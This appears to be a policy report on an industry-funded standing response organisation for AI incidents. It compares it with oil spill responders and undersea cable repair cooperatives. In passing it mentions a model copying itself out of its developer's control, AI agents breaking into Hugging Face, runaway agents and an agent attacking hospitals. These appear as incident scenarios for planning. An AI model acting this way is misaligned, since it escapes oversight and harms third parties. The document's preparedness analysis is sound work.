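# Industry-funded standing response organisations as a model for AI incident response

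## What a standing response organisation is, and why one is considered for AI

A standing response organisation keeps trained people and equipment ready between emergencies and collects fees whether or not anyone calls on it. They tend to appear where accidents are rare, expensive and beyond what one company would sensibly prepare for alone. Oil companies jointly fund crews and equipment to deal with spills, and owners of undersea cables share the cost of repair ships. Computer emergency response teams (CERTs) handle security incidents and coordinate fixes, some for a single employer and some for a whole country or industry. The companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (frontier developers) might set up something similar for AI incidents, meaning events in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm through misuse, malfunction, theft or unintended action.

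A standing response organisation has three defining features. It has paid staff and tested tools in place before an incident occurs. The firms that may need it fund it jointly through a regular fee (the standing charge), which is separate from the bill for any one response. Each paying firm also has a right of call-out, meaning it can make a formal request that starts the organisation's work on a particular incident. This is a working definition, because AI policy writing has no settled name for such a body. Most of the contrasts below were also constructed for this report, based on how the alternatives ordinarily work.

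### Retainers, mutual aid, insurance and public services

The closest thing to a standing response organisation that a frontier developer can buy today is a commercial retainer. A security contractor takes a yearly fee and promises to send investigators within a set number of hours. But the contractor decides how many investigators to employ, and makes money by promising the same people to many clients on the assumption that they probably won't all call in the same week. That assumption is reasonable for ordinary breaches, but less so if a flaw common to several AI models affects several clients at once. The contractor also has little reason to buy specialised tools for an event that may come once in several years, unless someone pays it to stay prepared.

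Under mutual aid, firms promise to lend one another staff, as electricity companies do after storms. This costs very little between events because nobody holds extra capacity, but it also means the arrangement can fail when the lenders are busy or have the same problem themselves. AI companies would face a further difficulty because the helpers would be a competitor's engineers, who would read the victim's logs and perhaps handle its model weights (the trained parameters that make up the model).

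Benjamin Gil Friedman, writing on the Oxford Faculty of Law Blogs (2025), proposed that frontier developers share liability for catastrophic damage beyond what the responsible firm could pay, on the model of the American state associations that cover the customers of failed insurers. Like insurance, this would compensate victims but would not provide a team to shut down a dangerous system. It would still complement a standing response organisation, because a company that owes part of the bill for a rival's catastrophe has a reason to want it contained quickly, and so to help pay for a team.

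A fire brigade also waits in readiness, but taxes pay for it, anyone may call it, and its officers can enter a building without the owner's agreement. A standing response organisation has only the powers its members grant it by contract, unless a law adds to them. A government could build a public service for AI incidents instead, but expertise is the obstacle. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a late 2025 study by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, judged that a handful of companies held most of the technical knowledge of advanced AI and that the US government was trying to catch up.

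### Sharing information, reporting incidents and responding to them

Much of the policy work on AI incidents concerns reporting, which can easily be mistaken for readiness to respond. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), an issue brief dated 12 May, distinguishes between the three activities named in its title. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

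Information sharing is the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among companies, researchers and governments. It mostly happens before anything has gone wrong, and it depends on trust, since companies stop sharing if they think a disclosure will lead to a penalty or a lawsuit. Incident reporting starts when an event meets a set threshold. The report goes one way, typically from a company to an authority, and is usually required by law. Incident response is the work of containing the event, limiting the damage and recovering, in real time and with incomplete knowledge.

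Since March 2025, the Forum's members have had an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The agreement allows recipients to use this information to improve their response plans in advance, but it does not provide for sending anyone to help.

The Frontier Model Forum also warns against assuming that a reporting mandate can replace response capability. A company can notify a regulator on time, and the regulator can file the notice correctly, even if neither has anyone who knows how to trace a stolen model. The Forum recommends that institutions build response capacity in parallel with reporting duties, on a scale that fits the number and severity of the incidents they expect. Its view should be treated with some caution, because it represents companies bound by reporting laws and the same brief argues for narrow, precise reporting rules. However,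 people who want much stricter rules also make the point about capacity, which supports it.

### Who responds today

For now, the company whose model is involved responds to an incident, with outside help. The Frontier Model Forum lists outside lawyers, forensic and technical consultants, cybersecurity contractors and, in serious cases, government agencies. American guidance assumes much the same. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which the US standards, signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA) published in October, contains ten voluntary practices. They ask the organisation that trains or tests an AI agent to build shutdown mechanisms, run drills, keep evidence, stop the unwanted activity, verify containment before restarting and notify the government. The government's own role is not yet settled. A White House task force said in October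 that developers must disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to remedy harm. Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026) recounts that the task force also put a senior Pentagon official in charge of designing a process for laboratories to flag incidents. Investigation afterwards depends heavily on the company. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how OpenAI investigated its own agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that EU rules require no independent external investigation of such an event.

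### Why response gets less attention than prevention

Frontier developers publish safety policies that specify which capabilities would trigger which safeguards. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that these policies concentrate on prevention and neglect what happens when prevention fails. Their internal triggers are fairly firm. Anthropic has its AI Safety Levels, OpenAI its High and Critical thresholds, and Google DeepMind its Critical Capability Levels, and the companies commit to withhold a model if the required safeguards are missing. The policies are poorly suited to events that involve several companies or hazard categories. Mengesha's examples include a cyberattack that compromises biosafety procedures in a research laboratory, and a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but then fails to improve itself. Existing policies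 have no explicit triggers or response procedures for such events, so the people who would need to cooperate might first talk seriously during the crisis.

Mengesha adds that even prevention that works 99 per cent of the time is unlikely to contain everything. Over a hundred independent occasions, such a safeguard has about a 63 per cent chance of failing at least once (1 − 0.99^100). He claims that additional effort may achieve more in response than in prevention, but he does not conclude that prevention deserves less effort.

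The benefits of resilience spread across rivals, customers and the public, while the costs fall on whichever company slows development, narrows a release or pays for standby capacity. Each company therefore has a reason to free-ride by waiting for another to pay. Companies also gain from vagueness, since a precise public commitment limits their options in later dealings with regulators and competitors. Without steady funding and specialist staff, readiness decays, and monitoring becomes an occasional check that warns nobody in time. Mengesha cites climate-policy experiments in which players had to contribute jointly to avoid crossing a catastrophic threshold. When they did not know where the threshold lay, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted it to succeed. AI companies face the same uncertainty, and they also cannot see what the others would do.

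This argument is based on incentives, without figures for what companies actually spend on response. However, a developer has strong private reasons to contain its own incidents, because its customers and reputation are at stake. Companies are therefore probably reasonably good at routine containment, but poor at work that mainly benefits outsiders and at maintaining skills that are needed too rarely for any single firm to justify. The case for a shared organisation is strongest in those two areas and looks weak for routine containment.

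Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry rather than a team. A public authority would keep a library of crisis scenarios, and developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies would file a plan for each, setting out what would trigger action, what they would do, and with what resources. The authority would look for gaps and overlaps, and a company that failed to act when its own trigger was met might forfeit a bond. Mengesha concedes that organisations might file detailed plans they lack the capacity to carry out. A standing response organisation could supply some of that capacity.

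Publicly available funding figures only loosely support the underfunding claim. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls known investments in resilience small compared with the $33.9 billion of private investment in generative AI in 2024 and the $500 billion over four years for OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project. Its examples of resilience funding include seed grants from the UK AI Security Institute worth up to £4 million in total, and $10 million from Anthropic for work on AI's economic impact. The OpenAI Foundation's pledge of $25 billion to causes that include technical work on AI resilience weakens this contrast, though it is unclear how much of that money will go to resilience, let alone to people on standby.

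### Gaps in plans, people and skills

Egan and colleagues examined the US government's preparations for AI incidents in November 2025. An incident could hit infrastructure, the financial system and defence at once, but they found that the agencies, AI companies and infrastructure operators that would have to work together lacked strong links. This concerned them more than staff numbers. The national plan for cyber incidents dated from 2016 and had no final update. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, had response playbooks for government bodies, but the White House's instruction to add AI to them had not yet been carried out. CISA's joint programme with industry had run two AI tabletop exercises (simulated incidents that participants talk through), both in 2024.

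There was also no working body to study an incident afterwards. The closest precedent, the Cyber Safety Review Board, had part-time members and no subpoena power. It completed three major investigations before the administration dismissed its members in early 2025. Egan and colleagues recommended joint work on the playbooks and regular exercises, as well as a new review board with full-time members and the power to compel evidence. The October 2026 practices have since filled part of the gap on paper by defining a "control incident" and recommending drills. These measures would make a response team more effective, but the team would still need an organisation to employ its members.

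A month after the CNAS study, the Athens Roundtable, a conference on AI and the rule of law, held a closed session in London with 36 experts from 12 countries. Its organiser, The Future Society, published an account of the session in February 2026, titled *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*. Under the heading "Response capacity exists on paper only", it reports that many organisations have plans they have never tested. Staff may have had no training, or had it so long ago that they have forgotten it or it no longer fits current models. Teams may not know which other teams they depend on, and uncertainty about who is in charge wastes time in a crisis. In aviation and nuclear power, by contrast, emergency exercises are mandatory.

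These are impressions from one meeting, and The Future Society states that they do not represent a consensus among participants. Nobody counted how many companies have tested response plans. But representatives of frontier companies and government safety institutes took part, and their complaints are specific enough for an outsider to check. The Future Society also recommends that governments require major developers and deployers to demonstrate their response capacity before they release a high-risk system. This response plan requirement would matter a good deal to a shared organisation, because companies that had to show capacity would have a reason to join and help fund it.

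Even with funding and drills, a standing response organisation would lack established techniques for some AI incidents. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from July, accepts that established practice can handle data leaks and privacy breaches. However, the field lacks clear ways to detect, attribute or remedy the theft of a model, tampering with it, or a model acting against its developer's intentions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats response as necessary, particularly where prevention is difficult, but acknowledges that preparing for unknown incidents is hard. This is a real objection to a standing team, which could train for the wrong events. The team would probably have to spend much of its time between incidents on research.

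### What people have proposed so far

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a full design for a responder that AI companies fund jointly, but several proposals address related problems. *A proposal for an incident regime* (2025) would have developers write a "national security case" before releasing a model. Any event that weakened a claim in that case would count as an incident, and a government agency would help to counter the threat. Cybersecurity Dive reported in August 2026 on SAFE, a scheme from an alliance that includes the Linux Foundation. Its members would have 72 hours to tell customers of a credible data exposure, four business days to report an incident to a common exchange and 30 days to publish a preliminary account. Raunak and Cihon's *AI Incident Management* (2026), presented at a government workshop, quotes the White House's AI Action Plan, which calls for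 adding AI to the incident response doctrine that public bodies and companies already use. These schemes rely on the state, on faster exchange of information or on each organisation's own staff, so a design for a jointly funded team has to borrow from other industries, and much of it will be new.

### Questions for a designer

Anyone drawing up such an organisation, or judging a proposal for one, has to answer roughly these questions, in this order:

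1. How do oil companies, cable owners and CERTs pay for readiness, who controls the capacity, who can call it out, and where has it failed?
2. Which AI incidents could an outside team do anything about? Often only the developer can switch a model off. With an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, even the developer cannot withdraw it.
3. Who should run the organisation, and what would stop its largest members from bending it to their own use?
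4. How should the members divide the standing charge, and what happens to companies that benefit without paying?
5. Which legal questions, such as liability, confidentiality and competition law, need an answer before the first call-out?
6. Who does what between the first alert and the final report, and who has the last word when the team and the affected company disagree?
7. How could anyone tell that the team is ready, short of a real emergency?
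8. Given all those answers, is a shared organisation feasible, and would it do better than retainers or a public service?

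## How oil companies pay for spill response

Every year, competing oil companies pay for crews, aircraft and equipment that most of them will not need that year. One large responder, based in England, is owned by the companies that use it. In the United States, oil companies fund a responder they do not control, and a federal law gives them little choice but to pay.

### A responder that its members own

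Oil Spill Response Limited (OSRL) keeps trained responders, aircraft and equipment at bases around the world. Over 170 companies belong to it, according to OSRL's *Membership* page. Participant members are international oil companies and national ones with large production. Their membership covers all their operations worldwide and makes them shareholders. Associate members, which have only a few operations or a joint venture, buy cover for particular sites. Shipping companies have a separate membership class.

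*Membership calculator*, on OSRL's older website, gives the formulas for the standing charge. A participant's annual fee depends on its worldwide oil production plus half of its refinery capacity. An associate's fee depends on how much oil it produces or handles per day and on the number of sites covered. Both formulas measure exposure to spills but don't count a company's past spills. A careless company therefore pays the same standing charge as a careful one of the same size, although it will probably pay more in response bills.

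The calculator also lists one-off joining fees of £50,000 for participants and £7,500 for associates. OSRL's current membership pages show no joining fees, so these figures may be out of date. According to OSRL's *Annual General Meeting 2025 Results of Resolutions* (2025), members set the annual subscription for 2026 at £186,630 per hundred shares. They also admitted two participants to band 6 with 100 new shares each, so each should owe £186,630 for the year, roughly what it might cost to employ one or two specialists.

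At the same meeting, members approved the budget and business plan and elected directors, including one to represent a particular membership band. They cast 13,433 votes, far more than the number of members, so companies with more shares, which also pay more, evidently get more votes.

### What the subscription buys

OSRL guarantees a response only to members. Non-members can ask for help, but they have to sign a separate contract at different rates, and OSRL doesn't promise to send a team. Under OSRL's *Service Level Agreement* (2022), a duty manager normally calls a member back within ten minutes. The member can then have up to five specialists for five days free of charge, followed by a full team of up to 18 responders. The member can also take up to half of the available equipment of each type and, if necessary, the whole core stock of dispersant, the chemical that breaks up floating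 oil.

After the free period, the member that called pays published rates for people and equipment, plus transport, customs duties and replacement crews. OSRL sends it a weekly cost sheet. The free days probably matter more than their cost suggests, because a company that is unsure how bad its problem is can ask for help before committing to a large bill. Companies do seem to call early. According to OSRL's *2025 Annual Report*, precautionary deployments account for a significant proportion of the time teams spent deployed.

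Equipment goes to whichever member asks first, regardless of membership band. No member can take more than half, so some is left for the next one, and OSRL can recall any extra staff it has lent if another member has an emergency. On its *Core Membership Coverage* page, OSRL promises capacity for two full responses at once. A third member who needed help at the same time would get whatever was left. This is a reasonable risk with oil, since a spill in one place does not make a spill elsewhere more likely.

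OSRL's accounts show how little of its money comes from responding to spills:

| Income | 2024 (£ million) | 2025 (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | 35.7 | 38.1 |
| Supplementary services | 53.2 | 39.1 |
| Training, exercises, consultancy and other preparedness work | 9.6 | 9.2 |
| Spill response | 3.3 | 0.6 |
| Total | 101.7 | 87.0 |

Oil Spill Response Limited (OSRL) mobilised its teams 23 times in 2025, but spill work brought in less than 1 per cent of its turnover, and it does not budget for any spill income. It aims to roughly break even and reinvests any surplus. It lost about £1 million after tax in 2025 but did not treat the loss as a sign of trouble. A year with few spills therefore does not threaten its finances, and it has no financial reason to want accidents.

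Preparedness work, which members buy separately, is the weaker part of the budget. In 2025 it contributed £2.5 million towards overheads, against a target of more than £3.3 million. OSRL links demand for these services to the oil price. Members seem to keep paying the subscription when oil prices are low but cut back on training and exercises. A similar body would do well to include a minimum amount of training in its subscription.

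According to OSRL's *Shipping Operations* page, its shipping membership does not cover American waters. The United States has its own system, set up in response to the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska.

### The Exxon Valdez

Just after midnight on 24 March 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez struck Bligh Reef in Prince William Sound. It lost 10.1 million gallons of oil (about 240,000 barrels) within five hours, according to *The Exxon Valdez Oil Spill*, a report to the President from the transportation secretary and the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (Skinner and Reilly, 1989).

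The Alyeska Pipeline Service Company, which ran the terminal where the tanker had loaded, was responsible for the initial response. Its plan aimed to start a response within five hours, but the first equipment took more than ten to arrive. The company's response barge was out of service for refitting, according to IncidentNews' *T/V Exxon Valdez* (1989), a federal log of the spill, and crews needed 35 hours to finish placing floating barriers around the ship.

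The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, found in *Adequacy of Preparation and Response to Exxon Valdez Oil Spill* (1989) that Alyeska had assembled people and equipment only for what it considered the most likely spill, of 42,000 to 84,000 gallons. The Exxon Valdez spilled more than 100 times that amount. Alyeska had also written a scenario for a spill of 8.4 million gallons, close to the actual size, but the scenario relied on outside resources to supplement Alyeska's own. Skinner and Reilly note that it assumed that about half the oil would be recovered.

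Alyeska once kept a dedicated team of contractors ready for spills. By 1981 the team was gone, and the company's ordinary staff took on the work as an additional duty. Officials told GAO that nobody had held a field exercise to test the response to a major spill in the sound. Smaller exercises had taken place, but Skinner and Reilly concluded that Alyeska made too little use of the criticism that followed them. This history fits Mengesha's warning that readiness decays without steady funding and specialist staff. About 8,700 tankers had crossed the sound safely since 1977, so going without a dedicated team must have looked like a sensible saving.

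There was also confusion about who was in charge. Six contingency plans applied to the area, but Exxon's and Alyeska's did not refer to each other or establish a chain of command. Exxon's plan had no information specific to Prince William Sound, and the only equipment it mentioned was a van and some sampling gear. Exxon took over the response on the second day, and Alyeska did not notify the state of the change, though it should have.

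The federal government was little better prepared. The Coast Guard believed it could take control of a spill after it happened, but could not require a shipping company to prepare for one. It could not set the size of spill that a plan should cover, or check that the promised equipment existed. Its clean-up fund held $6.7 million, which would have lasted less than a week if the Coast Guard had taken over from Exxon.

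A shared response team can be worth having even if it cannot undo most of the damage from a spill. Coast Guard officials told GAO that crews could typically recover 10 to 15 per cent of the oil after a major spill. A consultant estimated that, under ideal conditions, recovery might have reached 35 to 45 per cent if all the equipment available in Prince William Sound by August had been there in March. GAO concluded that preventing spills should come first.

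### From a voluntary pledge to a legal requirement

Three months after the spill, 14 oil companies pledged $250 million for five regional response centres. They admitted that the industry had neither the equipment nor the people to handle a catastrophic tanker spill (Los Angeles Times, *5 Spill Cleanup Centers Proposed by Oil Firms*). Each centre was to handle spills of up to 200,000 barrels, about ten times what the oil companies' existing local cooperatives could handle.

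The companies also had a commercial motive. Congress had just put off a decision on drilling in an Alaskan wildlife refuge, and a House subcommittee had voted to delay drilling off California. The director of a western oil association said the plan was mostly an attempt to regain credibility, without which companies would lose access to offshore oil.

Executives hoped to have the centres running within a year, which turned out to be very optimistic. In June 1990 the president of the American Petroleum Institute had to explain in *API* (DiBona, 1990) why the new organisation was not yet in place for a tanker explosion in the Gulf of Mexico. By late 1990 the estimated cost of the first five years had passed $800 million, three times the original figure, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *U.S. Petroleum Industry Forms Oil Spill Response Organization*. A later Oil & Gas Journal article, *U.S.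 Oil Spill Cleanup Firm Aims for Full Operation Next Summer*, put it at $1 billion.

A purely voluntary arrangement might not have lasted, because any company could have decided that its share was too high, and public anger about the Alaska spill would eventually have faded. But the Oil Pollution Act, which became law in August 1990, changed what companies stood to lose by refusing to pay.

The Act introduced a requirement that owners and operators of tank vessels, and of facilities that could cause substantial harm, submit a plan for dealing with a "worst case discharge". The U.S. Code's *Title 33—Navigation and Navigable Waters* defines this as the loss, in adverse weather, of a vessel's entire cargo or, for a facility, the largest foreseeable discharge. A company in Alyeska's position could no longer prepare only for the spill it thought most likely.

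The plan also has to identify private crews and equipment and ensure that they will be available. The company must arrange this before an accident, by contract or by some other means that the government approves. A contract must specify the people and equipment, the area they will cover and how quickly they will arrive.

From 18 February 1993, a company without an approved plan could not move oil through American coastal waters, as Crow (1991) explained to the industry in *Oil Spill Response Group Aiming for Full Operation*. The Coast Guard had issued guidance earlier but published its interim rules for ships only on 5 February 1993, so companies and their new responder had to spend heavily before they knew the exact rules.

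The Act leaves some room for weak plans. Companies must prepare to respond "to the maximum extent practicable", so they do not necessarily need the capacity to recover a whole cargo. The strength of the requirement therefore depends on how much capacity the regulator decides is enough.

### Why companies pay for MSRC

The organisation that came out of the 1989 pledge is the Marine Spill Response Corporation (MSRC), a non-profit company. The oil companies do not pay it directly. They pay annual dues to a separate non-profit body, the Marine Preservation Association, which provides all of the funding for MSRC's response capacity. MSRC's *Become a Customer* page describes the steps for a new company:

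1. It asks the association for a quotation, which depends on the nature and scope of its operations.
2. It joins the association and pays the first year's dues.
3. It signs a service agreement with MSRC. There is no retainer to pay, and the terms are the same for everyone because of MSRC's tax status.
4. It can then name MSRC in the response plans for its ships and facilities.

A company that skips the second step cannot take the third or fourth. It can still submit a plan, but it has to find adequate response capacity elsewhere. In 1991 this was close to impossible for a large shipper. Crow described MSRC as the only private company able to respond to a catastrophic spill, so companies effectively had to pay the association to ship oil to the United States.

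This greatly reduces the free-rider problem. A clean-up mainly benefits people who live and work along the coast, and nobody can limit that benefit to those who paid. Other oil companies also gain when a rival's spill does less damage to the industry's reputation. But the right to name a responder in a plan is a private benefit, which the association can withhold from companies that don't pay. Companies need that right to stay in business, so they will pay for it even if they would never have paid for a cleaner coastline.

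The arrangement depends on oil companies having few good alternatives to MSRC. The law requires adequate response capacity but does not mention MSRC, so a cheaper competitor could take its customers. That might be healthy competition, or it might mean that companies were buying the least capacity a regulator would accept. The Coast Guard's classification of spill responders is partly a safeguard against companies doing that.

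Conditions of this kind can also be hard on small companies. The Act separately required offshore operators to prove that they could pay for damage, and raised the amount from $35 million to $150 million. The National Petroleum Council, which advises the US energy secretary, warned in *The Oil Pollution Act of 1990* (1994) that firms too small to insure themselves would be at a disadvantage and might have to stop operating. The council spoke largely for the industry and wanted a narrower rule, so it had reason to stress the costs. Still, a large company can meet a fixed requirement much more easily than a small one. Dues avoid some of this problem if they rise with the volume of oil. The association originally charged each member according to the number of barrels it had moved in American waters the year before. The Act's compensation fund similarly draws on a tax on each barrel.

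By December 1991 the association had 22 members. It had given MSRC $270 million and arranged another $400 million in credit. MSRC was buying sixteen large response vessels for about $185 million. It planned to employ about 400 people at five regional centres and keep equipment at 22 other coastal sites.

### Who controls the response

The companies that paid for MSRC had little control over it. According to Oil & Gas Journal, its board would choose its own successors and include no directors from the petroleum or oil transport industries. The industry association would finance MSRC but not direct its operations. MSRC's president, vice-president and most of its regional managers were retired Coast Guard officers.

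MSRC has an independent board, whereas OSRL's members vote on the budget and elect the board. An independent board makes it harder for one member to direct crews away from a rival, or to withhold money from preparations it considers unnecessary. But it also means that the companies providing the money don't decide how it is spent. MSRC's president said that building the organisation had cost about four times as much as first expected. Much of the overrun was probably due to an unrealistic initial estimate, since the design turned out to need more sites and vessels, but a board of paying members might have scrutinised the spending more closely.

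The company responsible for a spill calls out MSRC, manages the clean-up and pays the bill. If the Coast Guard is dissatisfied, it can take control and give MSRC orders directly, but the company still pays. MSRC brings in local cooperatives and contractors, who operate its equipment under its direction. It lobbied for state laws that would protect responders from liability, as federal law does.

MSRC would not fight fires, salvage ships or transfer cargo from a damaged tanker, and companies had to make their own arrangements for small spills. It designed each region to respond to a spill of 30,000 tons, or about 210,000 barrels, but promised only to make its "best effort". MSRC still warns customers in its *Major Equipment List* that the capacity figures are estimates and do not guarantee performance.

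The 30,000-ton figure came from the size of the Exxon Valdez spill, but roughly 80 per cent of the tanker's cargo of about 1.26 million barrels stayed on board. The legal worst case for the same ship, the loss of its whole cargo, would have been about six times what one MSRC region could handle. It would also have somewhat exceeded the 1.05 million barrels that all five regions could handle together.

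The Congressional Research Service's *Oil Spills* (2023) shows that the volume of oil spilled fell dramatically in the 1990s, after the Act passed, particularly from tankers and barges. It says the Act was likely at least part of the reason, and names the high costs Exxon had faced and the Act's threat of broad liability as likely significant drivers. This suggests that the law made companies more careful, but provides little evidence of how well MSRC could clean up a large spill.

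### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 people. The rig sank two days later, and responders discovered a leak from the Macondo well, about 5,000 feet below the surface, that took 86 days to contain.

The government and BP, which operated the well, disagreed about how much oil had escaped. A federal court found that 4.0 million barrels had left the reservoir. Responders captured 810,000 of those barrels at the wellhead, and the other 3.19 million reached the sea. The captured oil was about 20 per cent of the total on the court's figures, 16 per cent on the government's and 25 per cent on BP's.

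Under MSRC's original design, one region was meant to handle a spill of 210,000 barrels. On the court's figures, the well released about 19 times that amount. Unlike a damaged tanker, the well also kept flowing for nearly three months, at an average of about 46,500 barrels a day, or another 210,000 barrels every four and a half days.

More skimmers and barriers could have collected more oil from the surface, but they could not have stopped the flow from the well. GAO had noted after the Exxon Valdez spill that skimmers broke down often, struggled with thickened oil, and became useless in high winds and seas. Even when crews can recover part of a slick in good weather, a flowing well keeps adding oil. Stopping the spill required equipment that could close the well or capture the oil at the seabed, and the industry had no complete system of that kind on standby in the Gulf.

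Cleaning up harm and stopping its source are also separate tasks in AI incidents. For example, a team might help hospitals restore their computers after an attack by an AI agent while the agent continues to attack others. If only the developer can shut the agent down, enlarging the clean-up team will not stop the attacks.

### The Marine Well Containment Company

Engineers capped the Macondo well on 15 July 2010. Six days later, ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell announced that they would build a system to contain future deepwater blowouts. *The Marine Well Containment System* (2010), an October presentation of their plan, put the initial investment at $1 billion, plus operating and maintenance costs. A new non-profit, the Marine Well Containment Company (MWCC), would own and run the equipment.

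An interim system was ready on 17 February 2011, ten months after the explosion. Massey (2011), the company's chief executive, described it to Congress in *Testimony on "Gulf of Mexico"*. Its main component was a capping stack, a heavy assembly that fits over a leaking well and either shuts off the oil or diverts it to ships above. The system could operate in 8,000 feet of water, 3,000 feet deeper than the Macondo well, and handle up to 60,000 barrels of fluid a day. The company planned to raise these limits to 10,000 feet and 100,000 barrels the following year.

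These are engineering ratings from an executive on loan from ExxonMobil, who had an incentive to present the system well. They do not show how it would perform in a real blowout. But in *Marine Well Containment Company* (2011), a July presentation to a federal safety committee, Massey reported that government officials had visited twice to inspect the capping stack and watch tests. The company tested the stack every quarter.

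BP joined early in 2011, followed by Apache, Anadarko, BHP Billiton, Statoil and Hess. Each of the ten members had an equal share and an equal vote, unlike in OSRL, where a larger company holds more shares. By July the members had invested over $1 billion, or at least $100 million each if they split it equally.

Together the members drilled about 70 per cent of the deepwater wells in the Gulf between 2007 and 2009. Other companies could buy access for one well at a time, and the first non-member applied for a permit on this basis in June 2011. The original plan was to charge non-members separate fees based on how much they drilled.

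Selling access one well at a time makes it harder to accuse the founders of shutting out competitors. It also tempts companies to let others build the system and pay only when they have a well to drill. To prevent this, the price for a single well has to include a reasonable share of the cost of building the system and keeping it ready, not just the small extra cost of adding one more customer.

Massey told Congress that the system met the regulatory requirements on containment, and that companies relying on it had received new drilling permits. As with the 1990 Act, an operator had to show regulators a credible arrangement before it could work. Idle deepwater projects are expensive, so this requirement probably gave companies a much stronger incentive to secure access than the small chance of having the next blowout.

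Companies drilling in the Gulf could also turn to the Helix Well Containment Group instead of MWCC. *Cooperative Containment Groups*, an undated guide in the oil industry magazine JPT, lists 13 Helix members, none of which appeared on MWCC's list. Most were smaller than MWCC's founders, although Eni and Repsol also belonged. An equal share of a billion-dollar system may have been poor value for a company that drilled only a few wells.

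Having two groups meant two sets of fees and some duplicated equipment, but it gave companies an alternative if one group charged too much. A third group, the Subsea Well Response Project, brought together nine large companies to cover the rest of the world. In each case the company operating the well remained in charge of the response. OSRL now provides subsea well services too, but under separate agreements and at extra cost, so membership alone does not cover an accident like Macondo.

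### Preparing for the previous accident

The largest financial commitments came soon after disasters. The 14 companies made their pledge three months after the Exxon Valdez ran aground, and the four founders of MWCC made theirs within a week of the Macondo well being capped. Companies were already pooling resources before both disasters. OSRL says it has worked with its members for about four decades, since before the Alaskan spill. Local cooperatives also existed in 1989, but they were far too small for a catastrophe. Companies seem to share the cost of ordinary preparedness without much prompting, but pay to prepare for the worst case only after it has happened.

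The law then helped sustain this funding. Members of the Marine Spill Response Corporation (MSRC) have paid dues for more than thirty years, although most have probably had little direct use for its ships. Oil Spill Response Limited (OSRL) shows that a response organisation can survive without relying on one country's law, but its members also use it to satisfy regulators.

Neither public anger nor legal pressure produced much foresight. MSRC based its regional capacity on the Exxon Valdez spill, and MWCC promoted its capping stack by comparing the pressure it could withstand with the pressure at Macondo. MWCC did add a margin for deeper water. As early as 1991, MSRC's remit included catastrophic spills from offshore rigs and platforms, which covered an accident like Deepwater Horizon, but the fleet it ordered was for collecting oil on the surface. Similarly, listing stolen models and runaway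 agents in an AI response organisation's charter would not show that its staff could contain either.

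## How cable owners share repair ships

Undersea cables carry over 99 per cent of the data that travels between continents. *The Future of Submarine Cable Maintenance* (Constable, Mauldin and Burdette, 2025) reports about 200 cable faults a year, using a figure from the International Cable Protection Committee, an industry body that also has government members. The annual number held steady from 2015 to 2024, even though the total length of cable grew by half. Fishing gear and ships' anchors are the most common causes. About half of all faults damage only the insulation, so the cable may keep carrying traffic and the repair can sometimes wait.

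There are more than 570 cables, and the average cable has a fault about once every three years. But slightly more than half of all repairs take place in and around Southeast Asia. An owner can't predict when its cable will fail, although the worldwide number of faults barely changes.

An old repair ship, whose operator has largely written off the purchase price, has fixed costs of $14 million to $16 million a year even if it stays in port. Constable and colleagues use $100 per kilometre as a generic yearly fee for access to shared ships. At that price, the owner of a 6,000-kilometre cable would pay $600,000 a year, or about 4 per cent of the cost of keeping an old ship for itself.

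Cable crews also get far more practice than oil spill crews. About 35 ships do at least some maintenance work, averaging roughly six repairs each per year. A team for serious AI incidents would probably get much less practice from real incidents than cable crews get from repairs.

### The Atlantic agreement

Cable owners in the Atlantic have pooled repair ships since 1965. Their non-profit cooperative, ACMA, has more than 60 members, according to Global Marine Group, which supplies it with ships. Members include telecoms companies and operators of power cables and oil platforms. ACMA hires ships, underwater robots and technicians from outside companies. Global Marine lists its depots for spare cable as Portland in England, Brest in France, Bermuda and Tenerife.

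The *Atlantic Cable Maintenance and Repair Agreement* (1998), a three-year contract, sets out the arrangement in detail, though some terms have probably changed since. It covered six ships. Two were based in Baltimore and the others in Bermuda, Brest, Portland and Vigo in Spain. Each half of the ocean had three ships, and at least two of them normally had to be available, though members could agree to make do with one for up to 15 days. When members didn't need a ship, it could take outside work, such as laying new cable, and they received a credit against their fees.

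Every member could sit on the management committee, which tried to reach unanimous decisions. If it could not, a motion needed two-thirds of the votes. Each company had one vote per "accounting unit", and its units also determined its share of the costs, so companies that paid more had more say, as at Oil Spill Response Limited (OSRL). But a meeting needed at least half of the companies responsible for cables to take part, in person or by proxy, so a few large owners could not meet and decide alone.

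In some regions, especially Southeast Asia, subsidiaries of cable owners run the ships. The parent companies can help pay for new vessels, but they also use their votes to keep the work with their subsidiaries. Constable and colleagues found that renewals are negotiated without competitive tenders, which makes it hard for a new operator to enter the market. A similar problem could arise if an AI developer sold forensic tools or computing power to a response organisation that it helped to govern.

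### Standing charges and repair bills

Under the 1998 terms, the standing charge covered a ship's depreciation, interest, permanent crew, upkeep and insurance. Members with cables in that ship's half of the ocean split the charge in proportion to their accounting units. The units seem to have depended largely on capacity, since the committee's appointee revised them when an owner added or removed capacity.

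*The South East Asia and Indian Ocean Cable Maintenance Agreement*, which took effect in 1986, split the charge among owners according to an adjusted measure of cable length instead of capacity. Length is now the usual basis for cooperatives. Capacity roughly indicates how much an owner could lose from a break, while length roughly indicates how often the owner will need a ship. A designer of an AI response organisation would face a similar choice between charging for the size of the possible harm and for its likelihood.

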